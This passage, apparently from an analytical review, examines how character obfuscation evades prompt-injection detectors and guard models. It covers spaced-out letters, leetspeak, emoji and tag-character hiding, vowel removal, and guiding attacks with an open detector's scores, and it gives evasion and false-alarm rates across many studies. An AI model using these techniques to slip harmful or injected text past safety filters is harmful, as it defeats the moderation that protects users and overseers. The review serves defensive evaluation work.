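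Broken tokens also can't fully explain why an attack passes the filter and still works on the protected model. Most of the open language models that Chester checked use BPE, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. A BPE model may split "finstructions" into much the same fragments as a BPE filter does. If it still interprets the word correctly, it must be better at recovering the meaning from fragments and context. Chester attributes this ability to size, comparing Prompt Guard 2's 86 million parameters with the hundreds of billions he supposes OpenAI's o3 has. A small classifier relies on intact tokens as a shortcut, but a more capable model can often work without them.

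The evidence supports a narrower claim than HiddenLayer's. A Unigram tokenizer probably protects a classifier against this particular attack, since it often keeps a familiar word whole when someone adds a letter. But it may not protect against other character changes. Meta's first Prompt Guard, which uses a Unigram tokenizer, had already failed against one such change by the time HiddenLayer published its advice.

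### Prompt Guard and the spaced-out letters

Meta built the first Prompt Guard on mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual member of the model family that resisted TokenBreak. In July 2024, within days of its release, a much simpler change defeated it. *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024), from the security company Robust Intelligence (now part of Cisco), reported that the detector failed when a prompt's punctuation was removed and spaces were added between its letters.

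The company tested 450 harmful prompts. According to Cisco's version of the report, Prompt Guard flagged all of them in their original form but only one after the change, a drop from 100% to 0.2%. The test included no harmless prompts, so the 100% rate may partly reflect a detector that flagged too much. Meta later dropped the separate "injection" label because, according to its Prompt Guard 2 model card, the category was too broad to be useful. But oversensitivity alone doesn't explain why the filter passed 449 of the altered prompts as harmless.

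Unigram can't help when spaces separate the letters of a word, because it has no better split to choose. If the tokenizer treats spaces as word boundaries, "s c o p e" is five one-letter words. Even if "scope" is in the vocabulary with a high score, it doesn't match any part of the text. With an added letter, the original word remains unbroken inside the longer one, so Unigram can still find it.

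Robust Intelligence discovered the weakness by comparing Prompt Guard's token vectors with those of the model Meta built it from. Fine-tuning had considerably changed the vectors for some words, including "poem", "passage" and "news", but had barely changed those for single letters, emoji and special symbols. The vectors for letters probably changed so little because isolated letters were rare or uninformative in the training examples, which gave the detector little opportunity to learn that a series of them could spell out an attack.

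This explanation fits the result, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The average change across all the tokens the two models shared was also tiny, less than 0.0003, and a classifier can learn a great deal in its later layers without changing its token vectors much. Robust Intelligence also didn't retrain the detector on spaced-out text to see whether the weakness disappeared.

Cisco says that Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it. Meta then addressed this type of attack in the design of Prompt Guard 2. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presented Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of a set of open-source protections for AI agents. Meta uses these protections in its own products.

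Chester examined the configuration file to see how the modified tokenizer resists inserted spaces. Before splitting the text, the tokenizer reduces repeated spaces to one, applies a standard Unicode conversion and removes the remaining spaces. For example, "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". Unigram then finds the words in the unbroken string. Spaced-out letters are rejoined in the same way, so "s c o p e" becomes "scope" before Unigram looks for the best split, and the classifier can receive the familiar token.

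The model card doesn't include a measurement of how much this change contributes on its own. Prompt Guard 2 was also trained on more data, including attacks that Meta's testers had used against earlier versions, and with a new objective that penalizes overconfidence on harmless text. Meta credits that objective for the large rise in detection at a 1% false alarm rate. The published results don't include a separate score for spaced-out prompts, so it's unclear from them whether the new tokenizer fixed the weakness completely or only for the simplest version of the attack.

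Removing the spaces also discards information about where words begin and end. Chester showed that Prompt Guard 2's Unigram segmentation can also be disrupted.

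## Evasion rates measured on prompt-attack detectors

Putting spaces between letters got prompt attacks past the first Prompt Guard, but that result covers only one change and one detector. Hackett and colleagues tested six prompt-attack detectors, including Microsoft's commercial one, against twelve ways of altering or hiding characters.

### Six detectors and two sets of attacks

The six detectors were Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, both of Protect AI's detectors, NVIDIA's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, and a detector that the company Vijil built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. The researchers could reach Azure Prompt Shield only through a web service, but they could run the other five themselves and see their confidence scores.

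The prompt injections came from a public dataset of 10,296 harmful and harmless examples. Its test portion contains 650 attacks, and 476 remained after the researchers removed the ones that were really jailbreaks. Another 78 jailbreaks came from a separate open collection.

For comparison, the researchers ran eight word-level attacks from older work on fooling text classifiers. These attacks estimate which words most affect the classifier's decision and replace them, for instance with synonyms or misspellings. The table gives each detector's average evasion rate under both approaches.

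| Detector | Injections, character changes | Injections, word changes | Jailbreaks, character changes | Jailbreaks, word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 87.95% | 14.76% | 91.67% | 35.58% |
| Protect AI v1 | 77.32% | 95.18% | 51.39% | 24.36% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 71.98% | 62.91% | 60.15% | 12.98% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 70.44% | 2.76% | 73.08% | 12.66% |
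| Protect AI v2 | 20.26% | 67.87% | – | – |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | – | 72.54% | 65.22% |

Character changes got more than half of the texts past every detector except Protect AI v2. It let through 20% of the altered injections, while v1 let through 77%. Both versions share a pretrained model, so the gap is more likely to come from differences in their training than from the tokenizer.

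The techniques also varied widely. These are averages across detectors for eleven of the twelve, all but added spaces:

| Technique | Injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden in an emoji | 100% | 100% |
| Text hidden in tag characters | 90.15% | 81.79% |
| Digits for letters | 81.18% | 94.62% |
| Backwards ("bidirectional") text | 78.69% | 99.23% |
| Upside-down text | 63.54% | 100% |
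| Accents, look-alike letters, zero-width characters, underlining marks, full-width letters | 44 to 76% | 44 to 76% |
| Deleted letters | 26.82% | 7.95% |

The perfect evasion score for emoji is a poor measure of how well the classifiers recognize attacks. The detectors' tokenizers remove the hidden text before it reaches the classifiers, according to Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, a summary from the company where four of the five researchers work.

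Most of the evasion, though, came from techniques that don't hide text. Averaged over the detectors and all twelve techniques, 66% of injections and 70% of jailbreaks got through. Without the two techniques that hide text, the averages fall only to about 60% and 66%.

Deleting letters was the least effective way to evade detection, even though it is one of the few changes that software can't reverse. A missing letter may break a word into odd tokens, but the surrounding words can still reveal the attack. Replacing letters with digits or turning text upside down can disrupt nearly every word.

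### How much the detectors missed to begin with

Azure Prompt Shield had a 71.98% evasion rate, but it already missed about 41% of the injections when the text was unaltered, according to the paper's appendix. Protect AI v2 missed about 16% of the unaltered injections.

Hackett and colleagues leave it unclear whether their evasion rates exclude such texts, but the rates appear to include them. For example, one word-level attack on Azure has a success rate of 63.03%, which is 300 of all 476 injections. The jailbreak averages also correspond to whole numbers of texts when all 78 jailbreaks are counted.

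If so, character changes raised the miss rate of Azure's Prompt Shield by about 31 percentage points, from 41% to 72%, which means it lost roughly half of the detections it would otherwise have made. Protect AI v2's miss rate rose by only about 4 points, all of it from the emoji technique. Without that technique, it missed 13% of the altered injections on average, slightly below its miss rate for unaltered ones. Some changes may have made the detector more likely to flag any text, but the researchers altered no harmless texts to check for false alarms.

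These differences are also approximate because the baseline and altered-text rates seem to come from different sets of texts. Azure's baseline detection rate, 58.92%, equals 383 of 650 texts and doesn't match any whole number out of 476, so the baseline seems to include the jailbreaks that the researchers later removed. That mismatch could easily explain a shift of 3 or 4 points for Protect AI v2, but it can't explain all of the rise in Azure's miss rate. Even if all 267 texts that Azure missed were among the final 476, its miss rate on unaltered text would have been 56%, still 16 points below the rate after character changes.

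If the word-level results include texts that the detectors had already missed, Vijil's detector and Prompt Guard can't have missed much more than 15% and 3% of the unaltered texts, respectively. Character changes then added around 70 percentage points to each miss rate. Azure and Prompt Guard have almost the same evasion rate on injections, but Prompt Guard lost far more of its ability to detect them.

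Azure Prompt Shield's evasion rate was lower for jailbreaks than for injections, but character changes probably reduced its detection of jailbreaks more. In an earlier Mindgard test, it missed 11% of unaltered jailbreaks. If that baseline applies here, character changes raised the miss rate for jailbreaks by about 49 percentage points, compared with 31 for injections.

### Why changing letters often beat changing words

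Character changes evaded the detectors more often overall than the more sophisticated word-level programs did. Averaged over the five detectors with results for each type of attack, character changes got 66% of injections and 70% of jailbreaks through, compared with 49% and 30% for the word-level programs.

One likely reason is how much of the text each method changes. A word-level attack alters a few chosen words and leaves the other tokens as they were, while a technique that swaps or decorates letters throughout the text can leave hardly any token unchanged. Some of the eight word-level attacks also misspell the words they choose, so the two groups differ more in how much of the text they change than in whether they alter letters or words.

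Hackett and colleagues suggest that changing isolated words has less effect on jailbreaks because those prompts are longer and more complex. The results for Azure Prompt Shield are consistent with this. Word-level attacks got only 9 to 12 of the 78 jailbreaks past it, and it may have missed about 9 of them even with no words changed.

Replacing a word with a synonym produces ordinary language, which, unlike text with unusual characters, resembles a detector's training data. The contrast is clearest for Prompt Guard, where the evasion rate was 3% for injections with altered words and 70% for those with altered characters.

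Protect AI's detectors show the opposite pattern, with word changes evading them more often than character changes. Word changes got 95% of injections past the first version and 68% past the second. Character changes hardly affected the second version. Both versions may rely on a few words to detect attacks, so that an attack passes once those words are gone. A company that tested Protect AI v2 only with character changes would think it much safer than it is.

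Word-level attacks work best when the detector reports a confidence score, because the score shows which edits bring the prompt closer to the threshold. Azure Prompt Shield reports no score, so the researchers used Protect AI v2's scores to decide which words to change, then sent the altered prompts to Prompt Shield. On injections, seven of the eight attacks improved, and the best reached an evasion rate of 73.11%. An attacker could therefore use a free, open detector to recover part of the information that Microsoft withholds.

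The same step helped six of the eight attacks on jailbreaks, but those gains involve very few texts. One attack's reported 33.33% improvement is an increase from 9 successes to 12. With only 78 jailbreaks, a difference of two or three texts may be due to chance.

### Mindgard's earlier test of Azure

Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, published in 2024, reports results on two Azure filters, Prompt Shield and a text moderation filter that scores content for categories such as hate speech. The company placed both in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo and used five character-level techniques: accents, look-alike characters, digits for letters, added spaces and zero-width spaces.

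The text moderation test used 1,000 posts from a white supremacist forum, 109 labelled as hate speech and 891 as benign. An attack succeeded if it lowered a post's severity score below 4. Character changes reduced detection by 83.05% to 100%, and word changes reduced it by up to 58.49%.

Mindgard gives the filter's starting accuracy as 90%, but a filter that labelled every post harmless would have scored 89.1% on this set, so readers can infer little from that figure about how many of the 109 hateful posts the filter caught at first. The 100% reduction probably means that none of the hateful posts the filter had caught still reached the severity threshold. It can't refer to accuracy over all 1,000 posts, because the filter would also have had to start flagging every benign one.

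Prompt Shield detected 89.03% of jailbreaks before obfuscation. Four of the five techniques reduced that rate by between 78.24% and 100%. *Security researchers circumvent Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety*, a report in the trade publication CSO, gives the drop as 89% to 7%. Zero-width spaces increased detection by 12.32%. A relative increase of that size from 89.03% gives 100%, so Prompt Shield flagged every jailbreak that contained them.

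Mindgard nevertheless warns that zero-width characters could get hateful posts past text moderation. The two filters belong to the same Azure service but apparently prepare or interpret these characters differently, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

Mindgard sells automated security testing for AI systems, so alarming results help its business. Peter Garraghan, one of the researchers, is its chief executive and a professor at Lancaster University. Its headline claims therefore deserve careful reading. For instance, the summary's "100% Evasion Success" refers to attacks such as the emoji technique, in which the classifiers had no text to classify.

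It is a weaker reason to distrust the underlying counts, because the company released the original and altered prompts, so others can repeat the tests on the open detectors. *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025) also accepted the study, one of 16 chosen from 34 submissions, and Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

### How the vendors responded

Mindgard found the Azure weakness on 20 February 2024 and reported the text moderation problem to Microsoft on 4 March. It submitted a second report, about Prompt Shield, in June. Microsoft closed the case on 18 June, rated the severity as moderate and said that fixes would follow. Mindgard says Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations by October 2024.

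Microsoft told CSO that it had strengthened its filters, but played down the risk, saying the behaviour was "limited to a small number of prompts" and didn't endanger other users because it was confined to the user's own session. The point about sessions is reasonable for a jailbreak, which a user types into their own chat, but less convincing for a prompt injection, because whoever plants altered text in an email or web page may be targeting someone else's session.

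Garraghan replied that Microsoft's security response centre had classified the findings as vulnerabilities. He argued that even if only a few prompts got through, the service wasn't working as Microsoft described it. In the later results, character changes got most of the 476 injections past Prompt Shield, so "a small number" is hard to defend as a description of the tests. The results don't show how often real users send such text.

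Hackett and colleagues' disclosure timeline doesn't include the dates of the measurements, so Azure's 71.98% could describe the service before or after the October mitigations. If the researchers measured it afterwards, the fixes left a large gap, but if they measured it before, the figure may already have been out of date when the paper appeared in 2025.

The other vendors heard about the findings in March 2025. Meta closed its review within two days, while Vijil, Protect AI and NVIDIA took between two and just over three weeks. All four acknowledged the report and agreed to publication. The timeline lists no fixes from them, although Mindgard said vendors were working on some.

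### Newer versions and a 2026 test

In 2025 Microsoft announced Spotlighting, an addition to Prompt Shields that helps it separate trusted input from untrusted documents, emails and web content. Spotlighting isn't specifically a defence against altered characters.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public competition in which participants faced a defence labelled "promptshield" while trying to plant instructions in emails for a language model. One team found that light obfuscation significantly raised its success rate, and that promptshield was sensitive to special characters. The team combined several methods and adjusted them by trial and error, so its results don't isolate the effect of character changes.

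*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 retest of the original six detectors, covering one of them and the successor to another. It compared detectors on ordinary prompt injections and on 405 attacks that contained leetspeak, look-alike letters or zero-width characters. It also measured false alarms on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security, which share much of their vocabulary with real attacks. The table includes a third open detector, DeBERTa-PI, for contrast.

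| Detector | Ordinary attacks missed | Obfuscated attacks missed | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 14.2% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 63.1% | 67.7% | 15.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 5.6% | 3.0% | 80.4% |

Shire and Kim found, as Hackett and colleagues had, that Protect AI v2 missed slightly fewer obfuscated attacks than ordinary ones. Its miss rate on ordinary attacks was also close to the earlier study's 16%. But Shire and Kim didn't test obfuscated and unaltered versions of the same attacks, so a difference of a few points could come from the choice of attacks.

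DeBERTa-PI had the lowest miss rates but also flagged four-fifths of the harmless prompts. None of those prompts was obfuscated, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on altered text.

Prompt Guard 2 missed about two-thirds of the attacks with or without obfuscation, which raised its miss rate by less than 5 percentage points. This result is hard to reconcile with the 97.5% detection that Meta reports on its private jailbreak test. Part of the gap probably arises because Meta's definition covers only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. About a quarter of the attacks in Shire and Kim's collection manipulate the context without an explicit override, and another 13% try to extract protected information.

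The small increase also doesn't confirm that Meta's new tokenizer fixed the spacing problem, because the 405 attacks didn't include spaced-out letters as a category. They also didn't include text hidden in emoji, which had defeated every detector in the earlier study. Shire and Kim tested no commercial service, and their attackers couldn't adjust a text after seeing the detector's output.

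## Misses and false alarms measured on guard models

Guard models are usually larger than prompt-attack detectors, so they should handle unusual spelling better. Tests on altered prompts partly confirm this, but some guard models have low miss rates because they flag almost anything with unusual spelling.

### Altered keywords in unsafe prompts

Bassani and Sanchez used a program to select the keywords in each prompt and altered only those. They used typing errors, one per keyword, and six kinds of camouflage: removing the vowels, putting full stops between the letters, putting spaces between the letters, splitting the word in two, swapping neighbouring syllables, and leetspeak. The table shows the share of the 100 unsafe prompts that each model missed. In the last column, the tester picks the most effective camouflage for each prompt.

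| Guard model | Unaltered | One letter replaced | Vowels removed | Full stops | Spaces | Leetspeak | Best camouflage per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
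| Llama Guard | 14% | 29% | 46% | 28% | 22% | 19% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 33% | 48% | 15% | 14% | 40% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 23% | 24% | 18% | 26% | 7% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 13% | 22% | 4% | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 8% | 17% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 6% | 23% | 38% | 15% | 11% | 5% | 51% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 28% | 50% | 28% | 34% | 23% | 64% |
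| Mistral 7B | 13% | 29% | 37% | 24% | 32% | 16% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's prompt | 2% | 15% | 36% | 30% | 40% | 6% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 42% | 49% | 29% | 28% | 31% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 43% | 55% | 29% | 27% | 41% | 64% |

Granite Guardian comes from IBM, ShieldGemma from Google and MD-Judge from academic researchers. The Defensive and Permissive models are NVIDIA's versions of the original Llama Guard.

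Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice. In February 2025 it accounted for 56% of all guard model downloads from Hugging Face. It missed only 3 prompts with spaced-out keywords, whereas the first Prompt Guard had missed nearly every prompt with spaces between its letters. The two tests aren't equivalent, since Llama Guard still received most of each prompt in normal spelling. But with a free choice of camouflage, the tester got 32 of the 100 prompts past it, up from 1 without any changes. (The paper's text gives 30%, which in its table is the figure for Llama Guard Defensive.)

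Removing vowels was the most effective camouflage, or tied for most effective, against nine of the eleven models outside the Granite family. But Hackett and colleagues found that deleting letters was the least effective of twelve techniques against prompt-attack detectors. The kind of text probably explains much of the difference. The harmful meaning of a short, blunt request may depend on two or three words, and removing all their vowels leaves the guard model little to detect.

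The miss rates in the last column are much higher than those for any single technique. Mistral 7B missed at most 37% of the prompts under any one technique, but 69% when the tester could choose among six. It must therefore have missed different prompts under different techniques. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which technique will work would need several attempts.

These figures are also imprecise. With 100 prompts, a measured miss rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%. Bassani and Sanchez warn that the good results don't prove robustness, because the prompts were plainly unsafe, and subtler ones would probably get through more often. They used only English and tested no commercial service. They also withheld their test materials for safety reasons, so other researchers can't simply rerun the experiment.

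### Flagging the spelling instead of the request

Camouflage barely increased the Granite Guardian models' misses, but leetspeak greatly increased their false alarms. The four models passed nearly all of the 100 harmless prompts in ordinary spelling, but flagged between 92% and 99% of the same prompts in leetspeak.

The next table compares the shares of harmful and harmless leetspeak prompts that several of the models flagged. Subtracting the harmless share from the harmful share gives a rough measure of how well a model still separates the two. The difference is zero if a model's flags don't depend on the content, however often it flags prompts, and 100 points if it classifies every prompt correctly.

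| Guard model | Harmful leetspeak flagged | Harmless leetspeak flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's prompt | 94% | 58% | 36 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 3% | 56 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% | 21% | 69 points |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 95% | 25% | 70 points |

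On unaltered prompts, Granite Guardian 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B both flag harmful prompts at a rate 99 points higher than harmless ones. Leetspeak removes nearly all of that difference for Granite Guardian and less than a third of it for Llama Guard. ShieldGemma 9B missed more harmful leetspeak prompts than any other model in the test, but it still separates harmful leetspeak from harmless leetspeak far better than Granite Guardian does.

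If Granite Guardian had decoded the words, it should have classified the harmless prompts much as it did in ordinary spelling. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the models learned to label camouflaged keywords unsafe regardless of the request. A model could conceivably decode leetspeak perfectly well and flag the prompt because of the disguise itself, but the flag would still provide almost no information about the request.

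Morse code produced an even clearer failure. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless, while the 8B version flagged none, so neither model's label depended on the message. A test with only harmful prompts would have made the 2B model look perfect and the 8B model look useless.

False alarms on ordinary typing errors are harder to accept than those on leetspeak, which a developer might decide nobody needs when writing to a customer-service bot. People using a small phone keyboard or writing in a second language can make such errors without trying to hide anything. With one error per keyword, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 40% to 62% of the harmless prompts, depending on the kind of error. The other three Granite models flagged 7% to 27%, and no model outside the Granite family flagged more than 3%.

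Granite Guardian's tendency to flag text that looks altered explains only some of its results. When spaces separated the letters of the keywords, the two 8B versions missed at most 1% of the harmful prompts and flagged at most 1% of the harmless ones. They could evidently still tell the two apart, from either the spaced-out letters or the surrounding words.

The other models show a milder form of the same pattern. Nine of the fifteen missed 10% or less of the harmful leetspeak prompts, and all nine flagged at least 21% of the harmless ones. Of the remaining six, only Mistral 7B flagged more than 13% of the harmless prompts.

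The study tested Mistral with two moderation prompts. Switching to MD-Judge's prompt reduced its misses on leetspeak from 16% to 6% but raised its false alarms from 30% to 58%. On unaltered text, the same switch cut misses from 13% to 2% and caused no false alarms. A developer who compared the prompts only on normally spelled text would not see the increase in false alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on how many altered messages are actually harmful. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages in leetspeak and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates in the table, Granite Guardian 3 8B would catch all 100 but also flag 9,108 harmless messages. Llama Guard 3 8B would catch 90 and flag 2,079 harmless ones, so 96% of its flags would still be wrong. If half of the messages were harmful, most of its flags would be correct.

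### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A model that reacts to the form of an attack should do worse when the form changes. Bassani and Sanchez tested this with a role-play template that asks the protected model to imagine nested fictional scenes. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every request inside the original template, harmful or harmless. When they rewrote the template but kept its logic, the model missed between 55% and 98% of the harmful requests, depending on the scene. They suspect the model was trained on the original template or something close to it.

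That experiment did not change any characters, but it suggests why good results on well-known alterations may not last. A guard model trained on common leetspeak may recognize those spellings but be unable to decode a less common substitution.

Young measured the drop on unfamiliar attacks more broadly, comparing guard models' accuracy on published prompts with their accuracy on 145 new ones, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. The test had no category for altered characters, so it can't show how guard models handle them. Qwen3Guard 8B, from Alibaba, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped least, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was already weak on the published prompts.

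Young suggests that the models may have trained on the published prompts, but the two collections also contain different kinds of prompts. Some of the new ones barely concern safety. One example asks for a late refund after a death in the family, which a harmful-content filter could reasonably let through. The 57-point drop therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the new prompts and a different idea of what a filter should block. It is still a reason to test guard models on alterations that their developers haven't published or trained on.

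### Newer guard models

Two 2026 studies cover newer models, but neither repeats the test of altered keywords. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. It tested dedicated guard models such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 only on plain prompts, where Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. On disguised prompts, it compared five prompt-attack detectors with 14 general-purpose language models asked to label prompts as harmful or not.

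One test set contained the same requests rewritten with 13 techniques, including leetspeak, broken-up words and role-play. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 85.7% of the harmful prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as a guard model, caught 84.4%. But Lakera Guard also flagged 53.6% of the harmless prompts rewritten with the same techniques, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.2. Across three sets with harmless prompts, the median false alarm rate was 50.4% for the detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models.

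Waibl and colleagues conclude that the detectors react to the form of an attack instead of its intent. That is a fair description, but the behavior is partly by design. The study counts a harmless question inside a jailbreak template as harmless, even though a detector's developer may want it flagged. This made the task easier for the general-purpose models, which were instructed to judge harm.

More capable models mainly improved by raising fewer false alarms. In five of six comparisons, the newer or larger model had a lower false alarm rate than its older or smaller relative, though in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and still caught about the same share of harmful ones. This pattern would fit better models being less likely to flag a prompt just because it looks suspicious.

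Harmful prompts written in ASCII art, which draws large letters out of smaller characters, got past almost all the models and detectors. The typical general-purpose model caught only 10.1% of them, and the typical detector caught 43.1%. Two detectors caught most of them but also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested dedicated guard models on 345 harmful Russian requests, each altered in eight ways, such as changing the capitalization, inserting symbols, spelling Russian in Latin letters or rewriting the text informally. They built both the test and one of the fifteen models in it, also called HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so that model's results deserve less weight than the patterns across the others.

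| Guard model | Misses, unaltered | Misses, altered | False alarms, unaltered | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |

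Twelve of the fifteen models missed more harmful requests after characters in the requests were altered. Qwen3Guard 8B lost only 7 percentage points, despite its steep drop in Young's test, so a model that struggles with unfamiliar requests doesn't necessarily struggle with altered characters.

The three exceptions were all versions of Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the requests in normal Russian but only 16% of their altered versions, and its false alarms more than tripled. Altering a text can't make its meaning clearer, so the model was probably flagging text for looking odd, much as Granite Guardian did in English.

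The rise in false alarms is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers altered only 450 harmless requests, chosen because they covered the same subjects as harmful ones. These requests are harder to classify even when unaltered. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of them in normal spelling, compared with 1.6% of all the harmless requests, and this difference accounts for close to a third of its apparent increase.

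Some false alarms came from everyday typing. Writing a harmless request in capital letters raised its chance of being flagged from 5.3% to 17.3%. Typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, an easy slip for anyone who switches between the two, raised it to 26.2%. Informal rewriting caused the most misses (30.7%), even though it was the least character-level change.

The best single threshold that Oblakov and colleagues found improved the model's average score by less than 0.001. Over seven rounds of changes to its training, reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other. All of these experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether a larger one could reduce both.

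### Altered replies

The tests so far concern prompts. An attacker can alter a reply only by influencing how the protected model writes it. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025) studied how broken words or emoji in such replies affect guard models.

They call the underlying weakness token segmentation bias. By their definition, it arises when tokenization produces pieces whose embeddings (the vectors that represent them) are distributed differently from those of the original tokens, which unintentionally changes how the model interprets the text. The definition sets no minimum for the difference, so it provides no test for whether a given model has the bias.

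To measure the change for a single word, the researchers compared the embedding of the intact word with that of the same word after inserting a separator. If x is the word and x̂ⱼ is the version with a separator before its j-th character, the similarity is:

sⱼ = cos(Emb(x), Emb(x̂ⱼ))

Emb turns text into a vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For "picnic" and "pic nic", a value close to 1 would mean the added space had barely changed the vector. A lower value would mean the vector for the pieces no longer resembled the vector for the word.

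In a test with 402 short offensive phrases, splitting words in the middle lowered the share labelled unsafe by an average of 12% across four open guard models. For one of them, the original Llama Guard, phrases with lower similarity also tended to get a lower probability of being unsafe. This fits the explanation but is indirect evidence, because it is only a correlation and the similarities came from a separate embedding model, which may divide words differently from Llama Guard.

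The researchers then tested longer texts. The table's middle columns cover 1,432 collected harmful replies, changed only by inserted spaces or emoji. The last two columns cover 552 replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in response to jailbreaks. All figures are miss rates.

| Guard model | Collected, unaltered | Collected, words split | Collected, emoji inserted | Jailbreak replies, no emoji | Jailbreak replies, emoji |
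|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 18.7% | 35.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 20.9% | 27.6% | 44.1% | 43.3% | 54.3% |
| ShieldLM | 21.6% | 60.0% | 90.8% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| WildGuard | 6.8% | 38.8% | 39.1% | 30.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.7% | 21.1% | 15.7% | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 15.9% | 22.5% |
| Gemini | 8.7% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 37.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 40.8% | 52.7% |
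| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 30.6% | 29.3% |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 34.6% | 43.1% |

On the collected replies, the four dedicated guard models missed far more after the changes, and emoji usually raised the miss rate more than spaces did. ShieldLM's miss rate rose from about a fifth to nine-tenths. The general-purpose models missed slightly fewer replies than before, and GPT-3.5's miss rate fell by more than half.

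Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have been trained on similar texts. GPT-3.5's improvement also looks like Granite Guardian's tendency to flag broken words, since splitting a word adds no evidence of harm. The study included no harmless replies, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 would flag an innocent message full of split words.

Nine of the ten models missed more of the jailbreak replies when emoji were present. The average share labelled unsafe fell from 62.4% to 50.4%, a 12-point drop separate from the one for split words. This experiment is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the emoji versions separately, so they may differ from the plain ones in content as well as emoji. A jailbreak also counted as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase, so some of the replies may have been harmless, and a guard model would have been right to pass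 those.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of jailbreak. For one that uses nested fictional scenes, ShieldLM flagged 71.9% of the plain replies but only 3.5% of those with emoji. Five of the ten models, however, flagged more replies with emoji than without. The researchers attribute these increases to too few emoji in the replies, but there were only 57 replies of this kind, so chance differences in what GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote could matter as much.

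Emoji may mislead a guard model through their meaning as well as by breaking up words. Adding a smiling face to short offensive phrases usually made Llama Guard rate them as less likely to be unsafe, while adding a rude gesture had the opposite effect. The emoji came after the phrase and didn't split any words, so damaged tokens can't explain the change.

Inside longer replies, the emoji's meaning had a less consistent effect. For one kind of jailbreak, the rude gesture emoji lowered GPT-3.5's miss rate from 72.7% to 42.6% but raised Claude's from 44.9% to 71.1%. All four dedicated guard models missed more replies with every emoji in the comparison, friendly or rude, so the break in the text seems to have affected them more than the emoji's meaning.

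## Obfuscation in public posts and email

Social networks and email services also filter text, but they protect human readers. A comment filter determines whether other users see a post, and a spam filter determines whether a message reaches the inbox. The writer still needs text that passes the filter and can be understood, but here understanding it depends on whether people can make out the words and are willing to try.

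### Hate-speech detectors in 2018

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from four earlier papers and altered the hateful texts in their test sets. Two detectors were character-based, counting runs of one to five characters. The other five were word-based, and four of those were neural networks of types common before BERT.

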